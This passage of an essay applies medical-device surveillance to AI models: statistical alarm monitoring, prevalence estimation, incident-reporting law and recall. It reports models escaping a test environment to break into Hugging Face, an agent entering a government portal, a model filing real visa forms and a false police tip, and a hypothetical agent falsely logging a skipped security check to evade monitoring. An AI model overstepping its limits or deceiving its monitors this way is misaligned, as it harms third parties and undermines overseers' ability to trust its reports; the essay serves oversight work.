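Even if the alarms are independent, their daily total is nearly useless for detecting a change in real danger. If dangerous exchanges doubled from 10 to 20 a day, the total would rise by 9 alarms, about an eighth of its standard deviation. Averaging over many days reduces the noise, but the rise would take about 550 days to reach three standard deviations.

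The same doubling is conspicuous among confirmed cases. If reviewers normally confirm 9 dangerous exchanges a day and one day confirm 18, the chance of a count that high without any real change is about 0.5 percent. Over a year of daily checks, even that would happen about twice by accident, so the developer still needs a sequential test. For 18 cases against an expected 9, the MaxSPRT formula gives

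LLR = (9 − 18) + 18 · ln 2 ≈ 3.5

If the test requires at least three events before it can signal, Kulldorff and Silva's critical value is 4.16 for a period with 1,000 expected events, which is about 111 days here. One bad day would not reach that value. A second would bring the total to 36 events against 18 expected and raise the LLR to 7, a clear signal.

This assumes that the trouble began when the surveillance did. If 50 normal days came first, they would dilute the excess, and MaxSPRT would take about eight days to signal. The cumulative sum chart discards most of the quiet period, so it would take only two or three days, though with somewhat more false signals. MaxSPRT therefore suits the weeks after a release, and a cumulative sum chart suits a model that has been running for months.

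Confirmed cases arrive late, and their number depends on how many alarms people read. If reviewers read twice as many alarms, confirmed cases could rise without any change in the model. Labels are often scarce in medical AI too. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues list this shortage among the main obstacles to monitoring. They cite a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

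If reviewers read only the alarms that a second monitor ranked highest, and these included 8 of the 9 true ones on a normal day, a doubling would produce 16 cases instead of the expected 8. A normal day would have about a 0.8 percent chance of producing at least 16. Reading only these alarms is nearly as informative as reading all 5,000, provided the ranking doesn't change.

The developer needs both the alarm total and the count of confirmed alarms. The total is available within the hour and changes when a probe breaks, a wave of attacks arrives or a new kind of customer starts using the model. The confirmed count is smaller and takes longer to produce, but only it responds to a change in a rare danger.

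### Estimating how common the danger is

A developer may want to know the true rate of dangerous exchanges as well as whether it is changing. Let p be that rate, s the monitor's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The share of exchanges it flags is

q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models, and estimates the error rates from human-labelled examples.

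The formula works well for common problems. Suppose a monitor for flattery has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and flags 4.95 percent of answers. The formula gives a true rate of 5 percent. If the false positive rate were 0.99 percent instead, the estimate would rise only to 5.01 percent.

For a rare hazard, a small error in f makes the formula's estimate useless. In the running example, q is 0.05 percent, and almost all of it is false alarms. If the developer underestimates f by 1 percent of its value, it counts 50 false alarms a day as true ones, and its estimate rises from 10 dangerous exchanges a day to 65. If it overestimates f by the same amount, the estimate falls to minus 45.

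Labelling more harmless examples won't fix this. Reviewers would need to label over a million false alarms, about eight months' worth, to reduce the uncertainty in the daily number of false alarms to even half the number of true ones. It is much easier to find the true alarms directly and divide by the sensitivity, which gives 9 / 0.9 = 10. This estimate still depends on the sensitivity, which a developer can measure only for attacks it knows about.

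Pinterest faces a milder version of the problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of each day's views that goes to posts that break a given rule. Pinterest samples posts with high risk scores more often, has a language model label the sample, and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. This method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

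When 0.1 percent of views are violations and the labeller has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about half of the views it flags are not violations. The company therefore treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect. It reruns the labeller on the same posts, then has experts check the posts that contributed most to the rise. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false positive rate is 99.8 percent of the measured rate, which is far too high for a correction to help.

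Low sensitivity causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of transaction agents in production and caught only about 20 percent of the known kinds of failure. If such a monitor flags nothing, the formula has no count to correct, so someone has to read a sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate the true rate. A developer that reports no alarms for a hazard has shown very little unless it also reports how many planted cases the monitor caught.

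### Signals with other causes

A sequential test can establish that a count has changed, but it can't tell why. The rise from 5,000 to 5,250 alarms could have at least four causes other than a fault in the model:

| Cause | Pattern in the logs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Alarms rise among new accounts and stay flat among old ones | Compare the same accounts before and after |
| New model version | Alarms jump on the day of release | Run stored exchanges through both versions and label the alarms |
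| Changed threshold | Alarms jump, but the scores don't | Recount the logged scores at the old threshold |
| Copied attack | Many accounts send nearly the same prompt | Count distinct prompts |

New users could account for the whole rise if they now generated a tenth of the traffic and their exchanges triggered alarms 1.5 times as often as everyone else's.

A jump after an update is harder to interpret, because the update may have changed both the model's behaviour and the activations the probe reads. The developer can separate these effects by randomly assigning half its users to each version and comparing confirmed cases. If the new version doubled the number of dangerous exchanges, reviewers would confirm about 63 cases in a week on the new version and 32 on the old, a difference of more than three standard deviations. The reviewers shouldn't know which version an exchange came from, and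 the monitors would need similar sensitivity on both.

When someone posts an attack prompt on a forum and 250 people paste it in, the resulting signal is false only in the sense that the model has not become worse. If the prompt works, the weakness was already there, and 250 people now know how to exploit it. The developer should count the copied attack as one weakness and test it immediately.

Better recording can make a new product look more harmful than the one it replaced. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of sequential tests in the US vaccine surveillance system, in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. The team found that recorded seizures had risen strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. The newer vaccine looked worse because children received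 it when clinics were recording more. A developer that improves its monitor in the same month as it updates its model could similarly blame the new model for problems that the old monitor would have missed.

Such biases can matter more than repeated testing. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured them with negative controls, which are outcomes that a product should not affect. They chose 93 for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, including bruised toes, and checked how often monthly surveillance wrongly linked them to the vaccine. When they compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, the results were:

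| Correction | Negative controls that gave a false signal |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% |
| Bias estimated from the other negative controls | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

Comparing each person's weeks after vaccination with their other weeks produced a false signal rate of only 4.3 percent without any correction. This supports comparing the same accounts before and after a change in AI monitoring. OHDSI's *Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data* quotes a researcher's advice to treat any signal from a comparison with past rates as false until a stronger study confirms it.

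AI developers could use negative controls too, by running probes for harmless subjects, such as gardening or tax returns, alongside the one for weapons. If an update raises the alarm rates of all the harmless probes by 5 percent, a 5 percent rise in weapons alarms probably reflects a general change in the traffic or the activations. The control subjects need to resemble the hazard in how often they come up and how users write about them. A developer would need dozens of them to estimate the usual size of the bias.

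*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume that data from earlier analyses stay the same. If reviewers reclassify last month's alarms under a new policy, the 5 percent limit on false signals may no longer hold. The simplest remedy is to keep the original labels for the current test and start a new test under the new policy.

### Checking alarms against what users report

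An internal signal is more convincing if the people affected also notice something wrong. Users rarely file formal complaints about chatbots, but they often react in the conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to judge whether the model caused this. The analysis uses only conversations from people whose settings permit it.

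Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. They are therefore worth checking, but a worsening mood doesn't prove a fault. If 1 percent of other conversations contained a violation, about 98 percent of those with a worsening mood would contain none.

One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the model supplied code that deleted entire rows without a backup. A probe might have flagged the exchange as risky, but the fault and the harm became clear only when the user ran the code and reported that the data were gone. In medical device surveillance, that report would change the case from a possible malfunction to an adverse event.

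The judging models also grouped the problems they found by model version. Using only the text of conversations, they reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5.1's gains in accuracy and complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. A developer could therefore compare this grouping with its alarm counts to see whether both point to the same version.

A developer needs to link each alarm to what happened later in the same session. Suppose a probe for unauthorised actions flags 2,000 agent sessions, and users complain about what the agent did in 40 of them. In 2,000 unflagged sessions of similar length and type, users complain in 8. The complaint rate is then five times higher in flagged sessions. If a new version raises the number of flagged sessions and the complaint rate among them stays the same, unauthorised actions have probably increased. If the complaint rate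 among flagged sessions halves as alarms double, the extra alarms may well be false.

An internal signal can be correct even when no users complain. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the violations Pinterest measured and confirmed user reports, partly because some people seek out content that breaks the rules. Similarly, someone who gets a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks has no reason to complain, and is more likely to be annoyed when the model refuses. User reports can confirm that a model deletes files or misleads people, but a misuse signal needs confirmation from reviewers, tests of the model or evidence from outside the conversation.

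Developers can also use reports from users to decide what to look for in a model's internals. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that this informal reporting worked because the problem was serious, widespread and easy to share, and that social media may miss subtler faults. They propose a permanent channel where users report problems with a particular system and the channel's administrator looks for patterns. A developer could train a probe on the reported conversations, run it on stored conversations from before and after the update, and estimate how many people had the same experience without reporting it.

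## Deciding which alarms must be reported

Once reviewers have confirmed a case, or a count has risen by more than chance would explain, the developer has to decide whether to tell a regulator. Device makers use a written list of triggers and deadlines to make this decision. AI developers now have several such lists, but most of their triggers are serious harms, which a monitor of internals can't observe.

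### What device makers must report

Part 803 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which applied to Philips, gives a device maker 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

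The malfunction rule is broad. A device malfunctions if it fails to meet a claim on its label, and in its guidance, the FDA considers a recurrence likely to cause harm if the chance of harm is more than remote. The company must also keep a record of how it reached each decision, including decisions not to report.

Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule for serious incidents. An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. A maker who isn't sure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway.

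| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US, Part 803 | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | 30 days |
| US, Part 803 | Event that calls for urgent action to protect public health | 5 working days |
| EU, Article 87 | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| EU, Article 87 | Death or unexpected serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| EU, Article 87 | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
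| EU, Article 88 | Significant rise in minor incidents or expected side effects | No fixed number of days |

Article 88 covers events that manufacturers would not report individually. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of these events if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer must specify the expected frequency, observation period and statistical method in its surveillance plan in advance, so it can't choose a lenient test after seeing the data.

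### Why malfunctions and trends suit alarms

In two of the four alarms from the chemical weapons probe described at the start, the model gave real help. One user ignored the help and the other carried out an attack. A rule about deaths applies only to the attack, and only if somebody traces it back to the conversation. The malfunction rule also applies to the ignored help, because a reviewer can establish from the conversation alone that the model failed.

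The reviewer must then judge what would happen if the failure recurred. Suppose one in 1,000 people who get such help would try to use it. A single leak carries a 0.1 percent chance of an attempted attack, which some people might call remote. If 250 people paste in the same working prompt, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22 percent. Software failures are easy to repeat, so a developer judging the risk should account for how others could reproduce the failure.

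The trend rule suits the much more common small faults, such as an agent opening a file it had no reason to open. The rule requires a normal rate for these faults, which a developer can state if it screens all its traffic.

Both of Article 88's conditions are needed here because AI services handle so much traffic. The service in the running example raises about 455,000 alarms a quarter. If they occur independently, the standard deviation is about 675, so a rise of less than half a percent would be three standard deviations. If statistical significance were the only condition, the developer would have to file a report whenever a new group of customers raised the number of alarms slightly. Confirmed cases number about 820 a quarter, so they would have to rise by about 10 percent to reach three standard deviations. A regulator might want to know about a lasting rise of that size in real weapons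 requests or unauthorised actions.

### The rules for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

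- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

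The deception clause is the only one that does not require harm, and it comes closer than anything else in these laws to a rule for internal alarms. A report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. It need not include the number of similar cases or how the developer found this one. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without names.

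New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, they shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader and included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would have covered many events in which nobody got hurt, but the wording was dropped during negotiations with the governor.

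In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition omits the device regulation's phrase "might have led or might lead". Article 55 therefore doesn't require developers to report that a general-purpose model nearly killed someone, even though EU device law would require a report if an insulin pump did the same.

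The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. The 5-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even by the model itself. Signatories then send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

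Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The article's start date was 2 August 2026, but it applies to almost no systems yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, delays the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already deals with injuries and malfunctions.

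No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that a model has broken out of its limits. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's term for AI, is designing a reporting process. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, although its leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

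The clearest federal text so far is the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). It defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. Such an occurrence counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The document defines a near miss as an occurrence that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It excludes actions that an attacker directed, so a jailbreak is not a control incident.

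Australia is planning binding rules. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering this, by emailing a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta describe. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new regulator and legislation that would require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. The official review of the incident, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".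 The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty and set no start date.

The FDA gives device makers 30 days to report a death, which is a poor deadline to copy for AI agents. That delay may be tolerable when a fault develops slowly in a piece of foam, but an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times in 30 days. A month's delay also looks bad when an agent has broken into a government system.

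### Two incidents in which nobody was hurt

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed a few days later that its models had carried it out, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

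Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Their view is understandable given the definition, since there was no known death or injury and breaking into another company does not in itself deceive the model's own developer.

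OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers and analysts disagree on whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable and warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear, because the attack caused none of the harms on the Act's list. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident.

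Device surveillance in the strict sense starts when a product goes on sale, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face incident either, because those models were in a test. A separate rule covers device trials. In the United States, a company running a trial has ten working days to report an unanticipated serious harm that the device caused. An AI system in testing can reach the outside world more easily than a prototype pacemaker can, so AI rules have more reason than device rules to cover testing.

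Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures involved milder events. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In another episode, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

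None of this comes close to meeting California's definition, and it's hard to match any of it to a harm on the EU's list. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like the control incidents in the federal guidance, which would make them reportable, though only voluntarily. Under the device rules, the answer would depend on whether the fault would be likely to injure someone if it recurred. An unprocessed visa form is unlikely to injure anyone however often the model sends it, but a false accusation of murder might. In both cases, a model under test acted on a live government website. If that kept happening, it would be a good subject for a trend report.

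The Philadelphia case also shows how much it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September. The police heard about it in early October and complained of a delay of roughly two months. But California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Anthropic would probably have met it even if the law had covered the tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, when a reporting deadline has no effect.

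The start of the reporting deadline is harder to define for alarms. Under the US device rules, a company generally becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees does, but a probe can flag an exchange that no employee reads. If the flag alone counts as awareness, the service in the running example would start 5,000 reporting deadlines a day, nearly all for exchanges that need no report. If awareness requires a person to confirm the alarm, a developer can postpone its duty to report by leaving alarms unread. The sensible compromise is to start the reporting deadline when a person confirms the alarm and set a separate deadline for reading the highest-ranked alarms.

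### A lie that did no harm

The hardest case for these rules is one that only internals monitoring is likely to find. Suppose a company's coding agent has to run a security check before it delivers a program, and record the check in a log that the developer's monitor reads. A deception probe raises an alarm, and reviewers find that the agent skipped the check but logged that it had run it. They rerun the task many times, and the agent often does the same. When they suppress the activations that the probe responds to, it usually stops. The customer's program turns out to be fine.

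The evidence is stronger than a probe score alone because it includes a false statement and an experiment. The results for this case under each rule follow, with the device rules applied by analogy.

| Rule | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US device rule on malfunctions | Depends on use | The agent failed to work as intended, but a recurrence must be likely to cause death or serious injury |
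| EU device rule, Article 87 | Depends on use | The incident must be one that might lead to serious harm |
| EU device rule, Article 88 | As part of a trend | One harmless lie is a minor incident, but a significant rise may not be |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | The agent deceived its developer's monitoring, but a skipped check hardly demonstrates a greater catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Probably not | The definition is essentially the same |
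| EU AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | No | None of the listed harms occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | None of the listed harms occurred, and the system may not be high-risk |
| US federal key practices | Yes, if the action is significant | Outside effects are not required, but reporting is voluntary |
| Australia's plan | Possibly | The review mentions misaligned behaviour, but there is no rule yet |

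Small changes to the facts would change which rules apply. If the agent had falsified the log to hide an attempt to copy its weights to an outside server, California's deception clause would probably apply even if the attempt failed. If the copy had succeeded, the Code's five-day deadline would apply too. If the agent had told the same lie to the customer and left the developer's log accurate, California's clause would not apply, because it covers only deception of the developer.

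How the model is used also matters. The US device rule covers malfunctions that would be dangerous in the same device "or a similar device" that the company sells. If a hospital uses the same model to check medication orders, an agent that records checks it never made could kill someone. Under a similar rule, a developer that sells one model for many purposes would have to consider the most dangerous of them. That standard is demanding, but reasonable if the fault lies in the model that all of them share.

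If the agent had run the check and written an honest log while the probe's score was high, none of these rules would require a report. A high score without a false statement or unauthorised act is not a control incident, and it is a near miss only if someone can show that a real incident was reasonably foreseeable. That seems right, because detectors often respond to something other than lying.

Another weakness of California's test is that the developer itself judges whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer decides it does not, nobody outside the company has to be told. Device makers make similar judgements, but they explain each one in a file that an FDA inspector can read. Requiring AI developers to keep such a file would place little burden on them.

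### The argument over near misses

In a GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara argues that although several jurisdictions already require incident reports, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face attack and some other incidents produced concrete lessons, but existing rules don't ensure that anyone will investigate the next incident or share the lessons. Hoefer argues on statistical grounds that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident is evidence of what failed once.

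*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and includes near misses in its definition of an incident. Some developers have moved in this direction without a law requiring it. OpenAI announced its own reporting scheme in September, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

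One objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could review. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year. A single AI service with 5,000 alarms a day would produce 1.8 million a year, of which about 3,300 would be true alarms. GovAI isn't proposing to report alarms, but "near miss" could be read broadly. Almost every jailbreak attempt that a safeguard stops creates some foreseeable risk, so it could count as a near miss, and participants in Anthropic's bounty programme alone made about 198,000 attempts.

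A narrower definition of a near miss would solve most of this. An event could count only if the developer's own safeguards failed and nothing but luck or someone else's precautions prevented the harm. A blocked weapons request would then not qualify, because the safeguard worked. The visa applications would still count, because 20 of them reached the live site without any safeguard at Anthropic stopping them.

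Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, disputes what the recent incidents show about models and blames faulty test environments, which he says long-established cybersecurity standards would have prevented. He still thinks Congress could plausibly set up a reporting system. Developers could report incidents before that dispute is settled. US device makers have to report a serious injury even if the user's mistake or a badly written label caused it, and they work out the cause afterwards. If several developers reported the same flaw in their test environments, those reports would be more useful than arguments about who was at fault.

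The more serious objection is that a duty to report gives developers a reason not to monitor their models. A device maker receives complaints whether it wants them or not, but an AI developer gets probe readings only if it chooses to build probes. A company that monitors carefully will find more faults, file more reports and appear less safe than a careless rival. Its reports can also be used against it in court. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

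Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that officials from the task force recommended in November that agencies ease liability for companies that disclose. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. Aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

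That limit should carry over to AI. A safe harbour should protect the report and the monitoring data behind it, but leave the company liable for what its model did. If it also covered the harm itself, a company could escape responsibility for an injury by being the first to describe it. US device law gives modest protection of this kind by providing that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device was at fault.

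Legal protection only removes a penalty for looking, so a developer with no probes would still have nothing to report. Regulators could require a minimum level of monitoring and ask how well it works. Suppose two services each have 10 dangerous exchanges a day. One has a monitor with a sensitivity of 90 percent and confirms about 820 cases a quarter. The other has a monitor with a sensitivity of 30 percent and confirms about 270, so its service looks three times safer if only the counts are reported. If both developers also had to publish the share of planted attacks they catch, readers could see that the lower count comes from a weaker monitor.

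### Cases, trends and raw alarms

The best answer to both objections is to treat confirmed serious cases, trends and raw alarms differently. Developers should report a case individually if a person has confirmed it and it either caused serious harm or is a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious harm if it recurred. California's deadlines of 15 days in general and 24 hours for imminent danger are workable for these reports, provided developers can send an incomplete first report, as EU device makers already can. Developers should cover copies of one attack in a single report that states how many people used it.

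Confirmed deception of the developer's monitoring should also go in this group, even if what the model hid was trivial. The coding agent's skipped check did no damage, but its false log entry means other entries may be false too, and the developer relies on such records to estimate every other fault. This rule would extend California's deception clause by dropping the requirement of catastrophic risk. It would add few reports if "confirmed" means that reviewers have found a false statement or an act of concealment, and have either reproduced it or explained it by experiment.

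Minor confirmed cases should go into a quarterly summary. Device regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept something similar. Since 2018 the FDA has let makers of many devices file malfunctions in quarterly summaries, and Article 87 allows periodic summaries of similar serious incidents once the maker has found their cause or the incidents are common and well documented. For each hazard, an AI developer's summary would need to give:

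- the number of exchanges screened, alarms raised, alarms read and cases confirmed
- the share of planted attacks that the monitor caught
- the dates of any changes to the model, the probe or the threshold

Without the last item, a regulator could mistake a new threshold for a safer model. The developer would also declare its normal rates and its sequential test in advance, as under Article 88. It would report as soon as the test gave a signal that new users, changed thresholds and copied attacks could not explain. Other developers could use much of the same material. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes formal incident reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. A summary without customers'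 data could serve both purposes.

Raw alarms should stay with the developer. In the running example, 99.8 percent of them concern people who did nothing dangerous, so sending the flagged conversations to a government office would greatly intrude on people's privacy and provide very little information. The developer should keep the scores, and for a limited time the flagged text, in logs that its staff and its agents can't alter. If a serious case turns up later, investigators can check whether earlier alarms pointed to it and when anyone first read them. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

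## Investigating a signal and correcting or recalling the model

Besides reporting a problem to the regulator, the maker has to find out what is wrong and correct or recall the product. In the United States, part 7 of Title 21 of the federal regulations describes how a recall should run, and part 806 requires device makers to report most recalls to the FDA. A recall can take years even when there is good early evidence, as it did for the ASR artificial hip.

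### Four years from concern to recall

DePuy Orthopaedics, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold the ASR hip implant in two versions, one that resurfaced the worn joint and one that replaced it entirely. In both, metal moved against metal. Registries measure hip implant failure by the revision rate, the share of patients who need another operation on the joint within a given time. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) recounts what the Australian registry found. The table also includes the notice that DePuy sent in March 2010.

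| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The Australian registry publishes concerns about the resurfacing version |
| 2007 | The registry finds that its revision rate is more than twice that of all other resurfacing hips combined |
| 2008 and 2009 | The registry lists both versions as outliers |
| December 2009 | DePuy recalls both in Australia, where over 5,500 patients have one |
| March 2010 | DePuy sends surgeons a notice about revision rates |
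| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both worldwide, after about 93,000 patients have received one |

Australia had about 6 percent of the world's ASR hip patients, yet its registry identified the problem three years before the worldwide recall. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports that 10.9 percent of Australian patients with the resurfacing version needed a revision within five years, compared with 4 percent for other resurfacing hips. DePuy acted worldwide only after the registry of England and Wales reported five-year revision rates of about 12 and 13 percent for the two versions. A report from the Parliament of Australia reproduces those rates.

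The March 2010 notice reminded surgeons to position the implant correctly and choose suitable patients, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 62 mm* (2010). This left surgeons to fix the problem, but the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists the cause of the August recall as "Device Design". An AI developer makes the same mistake if it tells customers to write clearer instructions when the model is at fault.

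Graves wrote ten months after the recall that it was still unclear why the implants wore so fast. A maker has to establish that a product fails too often before recalling it, but can work out the reason afterwards.

The ASR also had something like an internal reading. Worn implants released cobalt and chromium into the blood, and blood tests could indicate a failing hip before the patient felt pain, as *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes. But surgeons didn't know what level justified an operation, so the recall instructions used the test to decide who needed monitoring. Patients with symptoms or a steeply angled cup might have a blood test, and a level above 7 parts per billion led to a second test three months later. If that was high too, the patient needed closer monitoring, which could include a scan. Surgeons were to consider operating if a scan showed fluid or damaged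 tissue. A high probe score likewise justifies investigating a model further, but rarely withdrawing it.

### Judging the hazard

A recall begins with a health hazard evaluation. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the agency considers whether the product has hurt anyone, how serious and how likely the harm is, and who is at greatest risk. It then assigns the recall to one of three classes. The definitions below come from the eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the regulations, and the examples for AI models are suggestions.

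| Class | Hazard from the device | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | A widely shared prompt reliably produces usable weapons instructions |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | An agent deletes files that most users can restore |
| III | Harm is unlikely | An agent opens files it doesn't need |

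The FDA bases a recall's class on the hazard, not the remedy. It put both DePuy's notice to surgeons and the company's worldwide recall in Class II.

Suppose a developer's new agent deletes files without permission in 30 confirmed sessions a day, up from 10 with the old version. Most users have backups, so the fault looks like Class II. But if a hospital uses the agent to manage medication records, a deleted file could kill a patient. The FDA pays particular attention to the people at greatest risk, and a developer can do the same only if it knows what its customers use the model for.

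### Finding the cause

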